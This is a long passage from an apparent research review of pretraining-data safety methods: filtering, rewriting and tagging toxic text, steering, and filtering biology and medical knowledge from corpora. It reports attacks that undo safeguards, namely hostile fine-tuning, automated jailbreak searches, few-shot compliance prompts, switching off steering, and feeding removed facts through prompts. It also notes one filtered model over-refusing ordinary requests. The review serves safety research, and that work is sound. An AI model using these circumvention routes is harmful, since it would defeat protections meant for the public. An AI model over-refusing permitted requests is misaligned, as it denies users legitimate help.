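Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as podcasts, classroom lectures and other formats that explain the harm, producing about 100 billion tokens. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. The team then turned these refusals into articles with a moral lesson, because people also learn ethics from ordinary reading.

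The last change was a special token marking unsafe content, which the team inserted at random places in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. Korbak and colleagues had put a tag at the start of the text to select clean output. Here the tag is a warning signal at run time, in a procedure called SafeBeam:

1. The program keeps several candidate continuations of the answer.
2. For each one, it calculates how probable the warning tag would be as the next token.
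3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then chooses among the rest in the ordinary way.

### Filtering alone

All the models then went through the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards nearly all refused straightforward harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless material like this can weaken a model's refusals, so the test imitates what an ordinary customer might do by accident.

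| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training | Average on standard tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with score 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, with moral articles | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | about 8% | not given |

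Removing every page with a score above 0 made the model slightly more likely to comply. The researchers attribute this to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The paper mentions neither repeated training runs nor a control corpus with the same amount of text removed at random, so the five-point difference could be ordinary variation between two runs. A more cautious conclusion is that the strict filter brought no visible benefit on this test.

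The larger improvements came from text the team added. Refusal dialogues are much like post-training data, so it isn't surprising that a model pretrained on a huge number of them keeps refusing for longer. This supports training on refusals early, but it provides little evidence about the effect of deleting toxic pages.

The tag also worked better when it was introduced in pretraining. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time on a model trained with the tag only in post-training, compared with 8% on the model trained with it in pretraining. The 8% also depends on using SafeBeam, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out.

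### What rewriting keeps and loses

Rewriting does ten points better than removal in the table, but it doesn't always keep the facts. One printed example starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people "hanging from trees", and the parent explains racism in gentle terms.

The printed part of the dialogue leaves out the original's year and town. It also adds trees, which the original doesn't mention, and the mob in Duluth used a lamp post. PleIAs's rewritten newspapers were likewise less accurate as well as more considerate.

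Other teams have taken up the idea with stronger models or at a different point in training. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene posts, to reduce the toxicity but keep any useful knowledge. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), an existing post-trained model rewrites and judges continuations while the new model trains, and can judge them for safety and factuality as well as quality.

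### Adding toxic text on purpose

A month after *Safety Pretraining*, a Harvard team proposed the opposite. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model pretrained on more toxic text may end up less toxic if developers correct it afterwards.

Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal activity, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. For unit vectors v, the paper defines the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

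Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Suppose a developer reduces toxicity by moving the activity x a distance α against the toxicity direction v. The strength of some other concept, with direction w, then changes as well:

w · (x − αv) = w · x − α(w · v)

The last term is the side effect. If toxicity shares most of its direction with another feature, such as talk about religion, suppressing one also suppresses the other. The developer can suppress toxicity strongly without doing much damage to the other feature when w · v is close to zero.

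Li and colleagues first tested whether rare concepts are more entangled than common ones in a tiny network with 12 features and 4 dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable, because in any arrangement of 12 directions in 4 dimensions, at least one pair overlaps by 0.43 or more. The common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. A rare feature's entanglement started higher and fell towards that level as the researchers added more examples of the feature.

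They then trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough 4chan text to make up 0% to 25% of the mixture, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that no model lost clean text. They trained each version twice.

To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, the team fitted a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads, which are small components that combine information from different tokens. The probes had to separate toxic from harmless statements. With 25% forum text, their average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points higher. This gain was small, but it was larger among the best heads, which a developer would use to steer the model.

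### How toxic the steered models are

Steering here means shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The next table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% forum text. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much steering reduces general ability.

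| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
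| 10% forum text | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the forum text made the model more toxic, as expected. Weak steering more than reversed this and barely raised the loss. The 2.6 in the last row is very low, but the loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles the model's perplexity.

A fair comparison is at equal loss. At a loss of about 2.85, the forum-trained model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but marginally more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). So its advantage is clear with light steering but depends on the test with heavier steering.

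Few commercial products are known to use this kind of steering, so the results for common post-training methods may matter more. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the clean model had a Toxigen score of 39.3 and the one with 10% forum text had a nearly equal score of 37.6. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5. This correction is stored in the model's parameters, so it doesn't need a special program at run time.

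The team also ran an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. Under strong steering, the rate was 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other, but with 200 prompts that gap could easily be due to chance.

The benefit peaked at roughly 10% forum text. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, perhaps because their tendency to produce toxic text grew faster than the ability to suppress it. They were still less toxic than the steered clean model. With preference optimisation, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test.

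### How far the "bad data" argument reaches

Li and colleagues' result is too narrow to settle whether to filter toxic text, though they call it definitive. Their "clean" corpus had already been filtered with C4's blocklist, and their toxic corpus came from a single forum, 4chan, which has its own slang. The toxicity tests cover prejudice and abusive language, but they don't measure whether training on 4chan also makes a model better at recognising a fraud or a manipulative letter.

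The experiment also has no control with an equal amount of harmless forum text. Adding 4chan data adds informal conversation and more training tokens as well as abuse, so harmless text from another forum might have produced some of the improvement.

The ten percent share is also hard to apply to a commercial corpus. Ten percent of Dolma 3 would be nearly 600 billion tokens of abuse, and nobody has shown that a large model needs that much. The effect may depend more on the number of toxic examples than on their share, in which case the toxic pages that remain in any big crawl could already be enough. The paper says developers should find the best amount by experiment.

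More fundamentally, the better result depends on a later correction staying in place. Anyone with a downloaded copy can switch the steering off, which leaves the forum-trained model 15 points worse than the other on RealToxicityPrompts. Preference optimisation is harder to remove, but the paper doesn't test whether its effect survives further training, which is where the Carnegie Mellon models had differed.

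### When to add the safety data

In January 2026, the Carnegie Mellon group tested when in pretraining to introduce its method. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages and refusals, with or without the warning tags, at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until this material was introduced, the models trained only on safe pages, and they did so to the end if it never was.

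Under ordinary text generation, the base model trained on safe pages throughout was the least safe, and those that started getting the safety data at 20% or 60% were the safest. The order was similar after post-training. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, the best starting point was about 20% according to the paper's discussion, 20% to 60% according to its abstract, and 0% or 20% according to the caption of the relevant chart. The evidence therefore favours starting fairly early but doesn't establish exactly when.

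After the mathematics training, SafeBeam worked best in models that had started at once. This makes sense, because SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and an early start gives the model more practice. Probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in these models. But against an automated search for weaknesses, SafeBeam worked much better in models that had started at 20% or 60%.

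The study compares safe pages with safe pages plus lessons about harm, and finds that the lessons help. It doesn't confirm that filtering alone is harmful, because none of the four settings used the unfiltered corpus.

The models also differ in how much safety data they saw. A model that switches to the new mixture 60% of the way through training sees 240 billion tokens of it, while one that uses it from the start sees all 600 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest. That is a reasonable argument that quantity isn't the whole explanation, though keeping the amount equal would have been a cleaner design.

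The safe-only model answered 6.0% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had rewritten pages from the start. A filter might remove a lot of ordinary history and news along with the harmful text. But in *Safety Pretraining*, training only on pages with a score of 0 lowered the result on the same test only from 35.2% to 34.6%, so the drop seems to depend on the rest of the training mixture.

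### Retests by other teams

The two Carnegie Mellon studies share data, methods and several authors, which makes outside tests valuable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly about filtering biology, tested the Carnegie Mellon group's filtered and unfiltered 1.7-billion-parameter models against new attacks. One attack fine-tuned the models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, a far more hostile test than fine-tuning on mathematics. Another used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains examples of an assistant complying.

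The filtered models were only slightly more resistant to the hostile fine-tuning, and substantially more vulnerable to the examples in the prompt. The second result fits the naivety argument, since a model trained on few harmful conversations may more readily copy the pattern in its prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful requests, protected both kinds of model well, so the choice of corpus mattered less than the post-training.

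A year later, *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, tested the released model from *Safety Pretraining* alongside two of the group's own, all with 1.7 billion parameters. All three refused direct harmful requests. After hostile fine-tuning, the attack success rate for the *Safety Pretraining* model rose above 75%, about as high as for a model with ordinary pretraining, and it stayed above 60% with SafeBeam. The models differ in training data and post-training, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that the protection seen after mathematics training doesn't extend to deliberate attacks.

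The Tsinghua team's own method inserts a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. After an unsafe passage it also inserts the end-of-document token, so that the model learns to stop. When the method was used only in post-training, the model recognised 80% of unsafe answers. Using it in pretraining as well raised this to 91%, but precision fell from 98% to 95%.

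As in the forum experiment, contact with harmful text can help if something in training marks it as harmful. The method also resisted hostile fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 7% when the company added some of its own safety examples to the customer's data and controlled how each answer began. Without those two measures, the rate was 79.5%.

### Larger models, and a difference between habits and facts

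The Tsinghua team trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that its verdicts helped at every size. However, it didn't test removal at 4 billion, and every comparison of toxic and cleaned corpora in this dispute used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Results could differ for larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training tolerate low-quality web text and even benefit from it. Toxic text isn't low-quality in the same sense, but the finding is a reason to doubt that the best filter for a small model is also the best for a large one.

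Image generators offer a partial parallel. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), adding unsafe images to the training set increased unsafe output. Filtering therefore helped, and it caused no systematic loss of image quality. Models trained on no unsafe images still produced some unsafe output, apparently because they could combine harmless elements into something unsafe. Later training on only safe images made every model less safe.

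Supporters of filtering can still claim that, without other interventions, a model trained on less abuse writes less of it, which matters most for models that anyone may download and modify. Opponents can claim that filtering alone has done little to improve refusals, and that models trained on harmful text, with a label or a later correction, are easier to control. These claims are compatible, but the studies don't support the stronger claims that training on safe data makes a model safe or that training on bad data makes it good.

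O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering should work much better against knowledge than against habits. Rudeness and willingness to go along with bad requests are habits that require no special information, so a model can pick them up from a few examples in a prompt. A laboratory procedure consists of precise facts from a small number of documents, and a model that never saw those facts can't invent them.

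In one experiment, *Beyond Safe Data* found that removing harmful text did not reliably prevent harmful answers. The experiment trained small models of 135 million parameters on descriptions of an invented world of drugs and their effects. Stating that a drug causes heart failure counted as a harmless warning, while naming a drug in answer to a request for something that causes heart failure counted as harmful. All text of the second kind was removed from the training data. After harmless fine-tuning, the models still gave the harmful answer 43% of the time, because they could use the warnings to work out which drug had the requested effect.

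Rewriting did worse than deletion here, at 62%, whereas in *Safety Pretraining* it did better. The rewritten sentences described the effect as dangerous but kept the fact. That may be suitable for a racist essay, where the aim is to teach the model an attitude, but not for a recipe. When the team also deleted the warnings, the model gave almost no forbidden answers, but its accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

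## Removing dangerous scientific knowledge from training data

The drug experiment used an invented world, where the researchers could delete every relevant sentence. In a real corpus, sensitive biology is spread across journal articles, lecture notes, exam papers and news reports. Two teams published attempts to filter it out in August 2025. The more detailed one is *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien and colleagues focused mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and wanted a safeguard that users can't easily remove.

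The researchers tested for dangerous skills indirectly, using WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public test whose biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects close to hazardous ones. Its creators chose questions whose answers are harmless in themselves. The assumption is that a model that can't answer them probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

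The WMDP project had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology and 66,360 on biology in general. O'Brien and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to extract, from about 15,000 of the sensitive papers, technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the sensitive papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

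A program searches every document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This step uses very little compute and passes about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, then scores the other 8% in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, which is about a 1% chance of being sensitive. The team set the threshold this low because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

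A school lesson on how vaccines work might mention "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". Both terms are on the list, so the lesson goes to the classifier, which should let it through. A soup recipe has no listed terms, so it never reaches the classifier.

The labelled papers were all academic, but the same facts can appear in a lecture or an exam, so the classifier needed varied examples. A smaller Llama model rewrote papers in these other forms, and the 70-billion-parameter one labelled about 75,000 web pages. Building the filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. Rewriting the papers took about half of that.

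### What the filtered models know

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included many scientific papers. They repeated a little text in the filtered runs so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

Of the two main filtered models, the "strong filter" model was trained on data filtered without the classifier. This filter removed every document with two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The "weak filter" model had the same pretraining data, but its midtraining filter used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents and removed only 5.0%. For another model, the classifier was used in both stages.

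The table gives two scores for sensitive biology, both on selected WMDP questions. Guessing would give 25% on each of them and on MMLU.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, no options shown | MMLU | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% |
| Weak (classifier in midtraining) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 55.8% |
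| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 55.4% |

All three filters brought the model down to about chance on the version without options, but they removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on multiple choice. General ability hardly changed. The largest loss was 1.7 points, with the strong filter, on MMLU, which includes questions about biology and medicine. LAMBADA scores rose by up to seven points, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the paper reports 47.1% for the unfiltered model in one place and 51.9% for the same model in another.

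### Why multiple-choice tests mislead

A person who knew no biology could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer. Test writers tend to make the correct option longer by adding qualifications, and wrong options can be implausible for reasons other than length.

To test how much such clues help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, but if they had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. The team removed those 405 questions, and the multiple-choice column above shows scores on the remaining 868.

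The full test can be misleading, because the weak-filter model answered 57% of the removed questions correctly, against 34% of the rest. Its score on the full test was 41%, lower than the 46% from always choosing the longest answer, so that score is weak evidence that the model knows much biology.

The version without options avoids comparison between answers. The model receives only the question, and the program calculates how probable each answer a would be as a continuation:

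score(a) = (1/n) · Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the length of the answer, so a long answer gets no penalty for having more tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "both A and D" among the answers.

The filter might also have removed practice questions along with the biology, so that the filtered models did badly because they were unused to exams. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models nearly 99,000 practice questions screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on WMDP and the gap between them remained, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

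### Putting the knowledge back by fine-tuning

The hardest test of an open-weight model is to train it on the text its developers removed. The team fine-tuned its models on the 24,453 sensitive papers in two passes, totaling 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Earlier studies of comparable safeguards used at most 3,000 steps, usually on far fewer examples.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Circuit breaking weakened quickly under further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models gained no sensitive knowledge from Wikipedia, and they resisted training on the biology papers for more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. This makes sense if circuit breaking only blocks access to facts that are still in the parameters, since a filtered model has to learn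 those facts from scratch.

A filtered model can still learn the missing material, though. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. Their own study filtered the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but fine-tuning on the missing data reversed it, at a cost of about $80 in computing time for the largest model.

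O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run 100 can run a few thousand more. They expect the data to be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and finding hazardous text would take more expertise than assembling harmless substitutes did. That sum includes writing the test questions, so the papers alone would have cost less. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how much the right text would help an attacker. Filtering therefore seems to offer real protection against people who lack the data or the skill to choose it, but little against people who have both.

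The team also had Claude rewrite the sensitive biology papers with wrong facts and mixed the false versions into midtraining, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain. This mostly didn't help, and in several tests the models' scores on sensitive biology went up. The false papers may have taught them enough vocabulary to guess better.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways to score a document:

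- **Fine-tuned classifier:** a small language model, trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- **Prompted classifier:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which receives written rules and judges whether the document breaks them.
- **Holdout loss:** the difference in loss between an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document is probably harmful.
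- **fastText:** the word-based method that many web corpora use for quality.
- **Name matching:** how often names from a list of sensitive terms occur in the document.

The team had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so it generated some. Claude answered ordinary science questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version of Claude without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one with 0.94.

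Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team scanned everything with the fine-tuned classifier and tried adding either the name list or the prompted classifier. The name list made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step cancelled the benefit of filtering, and the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

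Chen and colleagues suspect that the generated test documents were too unlike real ones. A chatbot's answer to an exam question is short and stays on the subject, while a web page may give a sensitive fact in one paragraph of a long article about something else. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to convey with examples. A third possibility is that the second step mainly restored documents the first had flagged, including informative ones written for harmless purposes. The prompted classifier never filtered a corpus by itself, so the result doesn't show that it is the worse filter.

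With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The post calls this a 33% reduction, which sounds like much more than 2.9 points. The difference comes from subtracting what a guesser would get:

- without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

This is a reasonable way to count, because guessing alone would score about 25%. But it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4, and if that is one standard error, the true reduction could easily be from 22% to 44%. The team also tested several thresholds, and the 33% is the result for one of them. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the lead over chance by 46% across all 1,273 biology questions.

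The low starting score is a bigger concern. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7%, while always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so the model showed very little knowledge for a filter to remove. The experiment was otherwise well controlled, since both corpora had the same number of documents. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, chemistry, biology, prose or code. Mathematics scores varied too much between thresholds to show a clear pattern. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic did not test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

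### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole article even if only one paragraph is a problem. Models can also learn from small fragments. GPT-2, which was trained on English pages, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore tried to remove only the unwanted tokens.

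They chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a neighbouring subject. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any truly dangerous ability but enough to learn medicine well enough for a filter to make a visible difference.

The hard part is to label single tokens. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. From one built for Google's Gemma 2 model they selected 600 features with medical descriptions, then labelled a sample of text:

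1. Mark a token as medical if at least two of these features respond to it far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the mean).
2. Mark the token next to a medical one if any of the features responds to it at all.
3. Repeat the second step until no more tokens change.

The repetition lets the label spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". Running Gemma on the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions, because "virus" may be a medical or a computing term depending on what comes after it.

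The simplest way to use the labels is to change the training loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Loss masking sets the mask mₜ to 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "The council will pay a nurse to insert the catheter at home," the model isn't trained to predict "insert the catheter", but it can still use those words when it predicts "at home". Removal, the stricter method, also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them. PG-19 did something similar with offensive words, but in removal the model isn't trained to predict the placeholder.

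### How token filtering performs

Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on text with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

They then measured how the effect changes with model size. The slowdown is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. With either method, the slowdown was larger for bigger models.

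The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less certain than the direction of the result because it depends on extending the curve to models smaller than any in the comparison. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model compared (61 million parameters) would have used about 1/900 of the computation of the largest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown lies well outside that range.

Masking also changes loss directly, so the researchers tested the largest models in other ways. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly lower than the unfiltered model in biology, and no lower in other subjects. Claude judged their written answers to common health questions correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's (the text and a chart caption give different factors). One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another sounded sensible but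 linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease, which could frighten a user who doesn't know about the filter.

Token removal was also the hardest method to undo by fine-tuning. The researchers compared it with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activity on a chosen subject. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. Models trained with loss masking and document filtering needed 3 times and 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, respectively.

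Label accuracy still matters. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate by removing nearly all the medical text, though it also removes much harmless text. Larger models recover better from losing the harmless text, but the strictest filters lowered ability in every subject.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

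A developer can let the model learn from unwanted text instead of filtering it out, but confine what it learns to a part of the network that is easy to delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently during training. In one experiment, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other units in each layer.

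| Text | Parts of the network in use | Parts that training changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled unwanted | All | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled harmless | All but the reserved part | All but the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero. The model can still work without them because it was already trained on harmless text with them switched off.

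The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. When a filter overlooks a harmful document, the whole network trains on it. With confinement, an overlooked document tends to change mostly the reserved part, probably because that part already predicts such text well. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and deliberately leaving some of it unlabelled. The model learned a good deal of Spanish from just a few missed stories under ordinary filtering. It learned less under confinement, although its English was somewhat worse.

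They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Confinement gave a better balance than either of two filters, a milder one that deleted biology articles and a strict one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Fine-tuning restored the biology after 92 million tokens with either confinement or the strict filter, 85 million with the milder filter, and only 13 million with RMU. Confinement is therefore no harder to reverse than strict filtering, but it keeps more of the neighbouring subjects.

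It also yields two models from one training run, as Maiwald and colleagues point out. A company could give the complete model to approved laboratories and the reduced one to everyone else. The evidence so far comes from very small models. Less knowledge leaked out of the reserved part as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but commercial models are far larger.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

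A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive papers, and asked filtered models these questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models did well when they had the abstract. Someone who gives such a model a search tool may therefore get back much of what the filter removed.

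Circuit breaking did better here because it stops the model from using text in its prompt. Models with both protections resisted the widest range of attacks, but no model resisted being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

The paper replies that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This reply is fair for a small model that copies out a fact, but less convincing for a more capable one, which could explain the document to a beginner or combine it with others. The objection is also weaker when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because the company can check what goes into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues see an opportunity in this, since a company could connect a filtered model to a scientific library restricted to approved users.

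### The useful biology that goes with it

The blocklist found 98% of the sensitive documents in a test set of scientific texts, and 58% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. Given the make-up of the set, it must have flagged more than half of the harmless documents, most of which were about general biology. This isn't surprising, because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

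Filtered models scored nearly as well on MMLU as unfiltered ones, and Anthropic found no significant loss on chemistry and biology questions. A model can evidently learn school and college biology from the documents that remain. Using the classifier in both stages worked about as well as using the blocklist alone, so a developer can keep many of the flagged documents with little loss of safety.

But these tests mostly cover textbook knowledge. A researcher who develops vaccines needs the specialised literature, and part of WMDP covers viral vectors, which are also used in gene therapy. A model that scores lower on WMDP may therefore be less useful to that researcher. Better classifiers can't fully solve this, because some facts are useful for both medicine and weapons. A company could solve it by offering different users separate versions of the model, if it has a reliable way to decide who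 gets the complete one.

### Whether larger models can fill the gap

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples their filter misses, or work it out from related material. Filtering could therefore become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. The small-scale experiment with invented drugs gives some reason for concern, because its models reconstructed forbidden answers from permitted warnings.

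In the measurements so far, however, filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters in the medical experiments and 3 billion in the protein ones. Filtered models still improved as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000-fold, a developer would need 7,000 times as much computation to train a filtered model that predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model did. A filter may therefore delay a dangerous ability by several generations of models without preventing it.

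None of these experiments used a model close to the size of a leading commercial one. *Deep Ignorance* used the largest models, but they were all the same size, so it can't show how results change with model size.

### What WMDP leaves out

WMDP tests factual knowledge, not whether a model could plan an experiment, work out why one failed or guide a beginner through laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues say that it doesn't measure biological risk directly. A low score is some evidence that a model lacks the background to give such help, but a high score doesn't prove that it could.

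Some of the papers that supplied the blocklist and trained the classifier were also used to write the questions in WMDP. The filter therefore removes text similar to the test's sources, and might do worse on hazards that nobody had in mind when selecting the papers. However, the fine-tuning attack used the same papers, which are almost ideal training material for the test, so the filtered models' resistance to it is more impressive.

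The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model also scored low, at 53% on all the biology questions, compared with 72% for a Llama model of similar size. Removing knowledge may be easier when a model has learned little to begin with. A more convincing test would use a stronger model and private questions written by experts who had not seen the filter.

### Why knowledge may differ from toxicity

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish habits, which they call propensities, from precise facts that only a few documents contain, and the biology results fit this distinction. They accept the toxicity researchers' argument that a model may need to know about harmful behaviour to avoid it, but only for propensities.

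Their retest of the Carnegie Mellon models fits this account, as does a study from the same year that suppressed knowledge in models with up to 500 million parameters. Rathi and Radford offer a possible explanation. A model trained without toxic pages still learns every word it needs for an insult, because those words also occur in harmless text, but filtering out medical tokens removes the medical vocabulary itself or leaves it unfamiliar to the model.

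This could also explain an unexpected result in their study. When they trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others, the model with token removal refused held-out health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not start refusing ordinary requests. Recognising an unfamiliar subject may require little more than detecting that it's unfamiliar, whereas recognising abuse requires judging how someone uses familiar words. The skill is crude, as the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. It also depended on the type of filter, since the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

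The hypothesis still needs a direct test. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and answered exam questions, whereas the toxicity models had 1.7 billion and responded to harmful requests. A fair comparison would remove biology from one copy of a corpus and toxicity from another, then train models of the same size and attack them in the same way. Some abilities may not fall clearly on either side. Breaking into computer systems, for example, takes specific facts but also ordinary programming skill, which no developer would want to filter out.

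## Removing text about misbehaving AI

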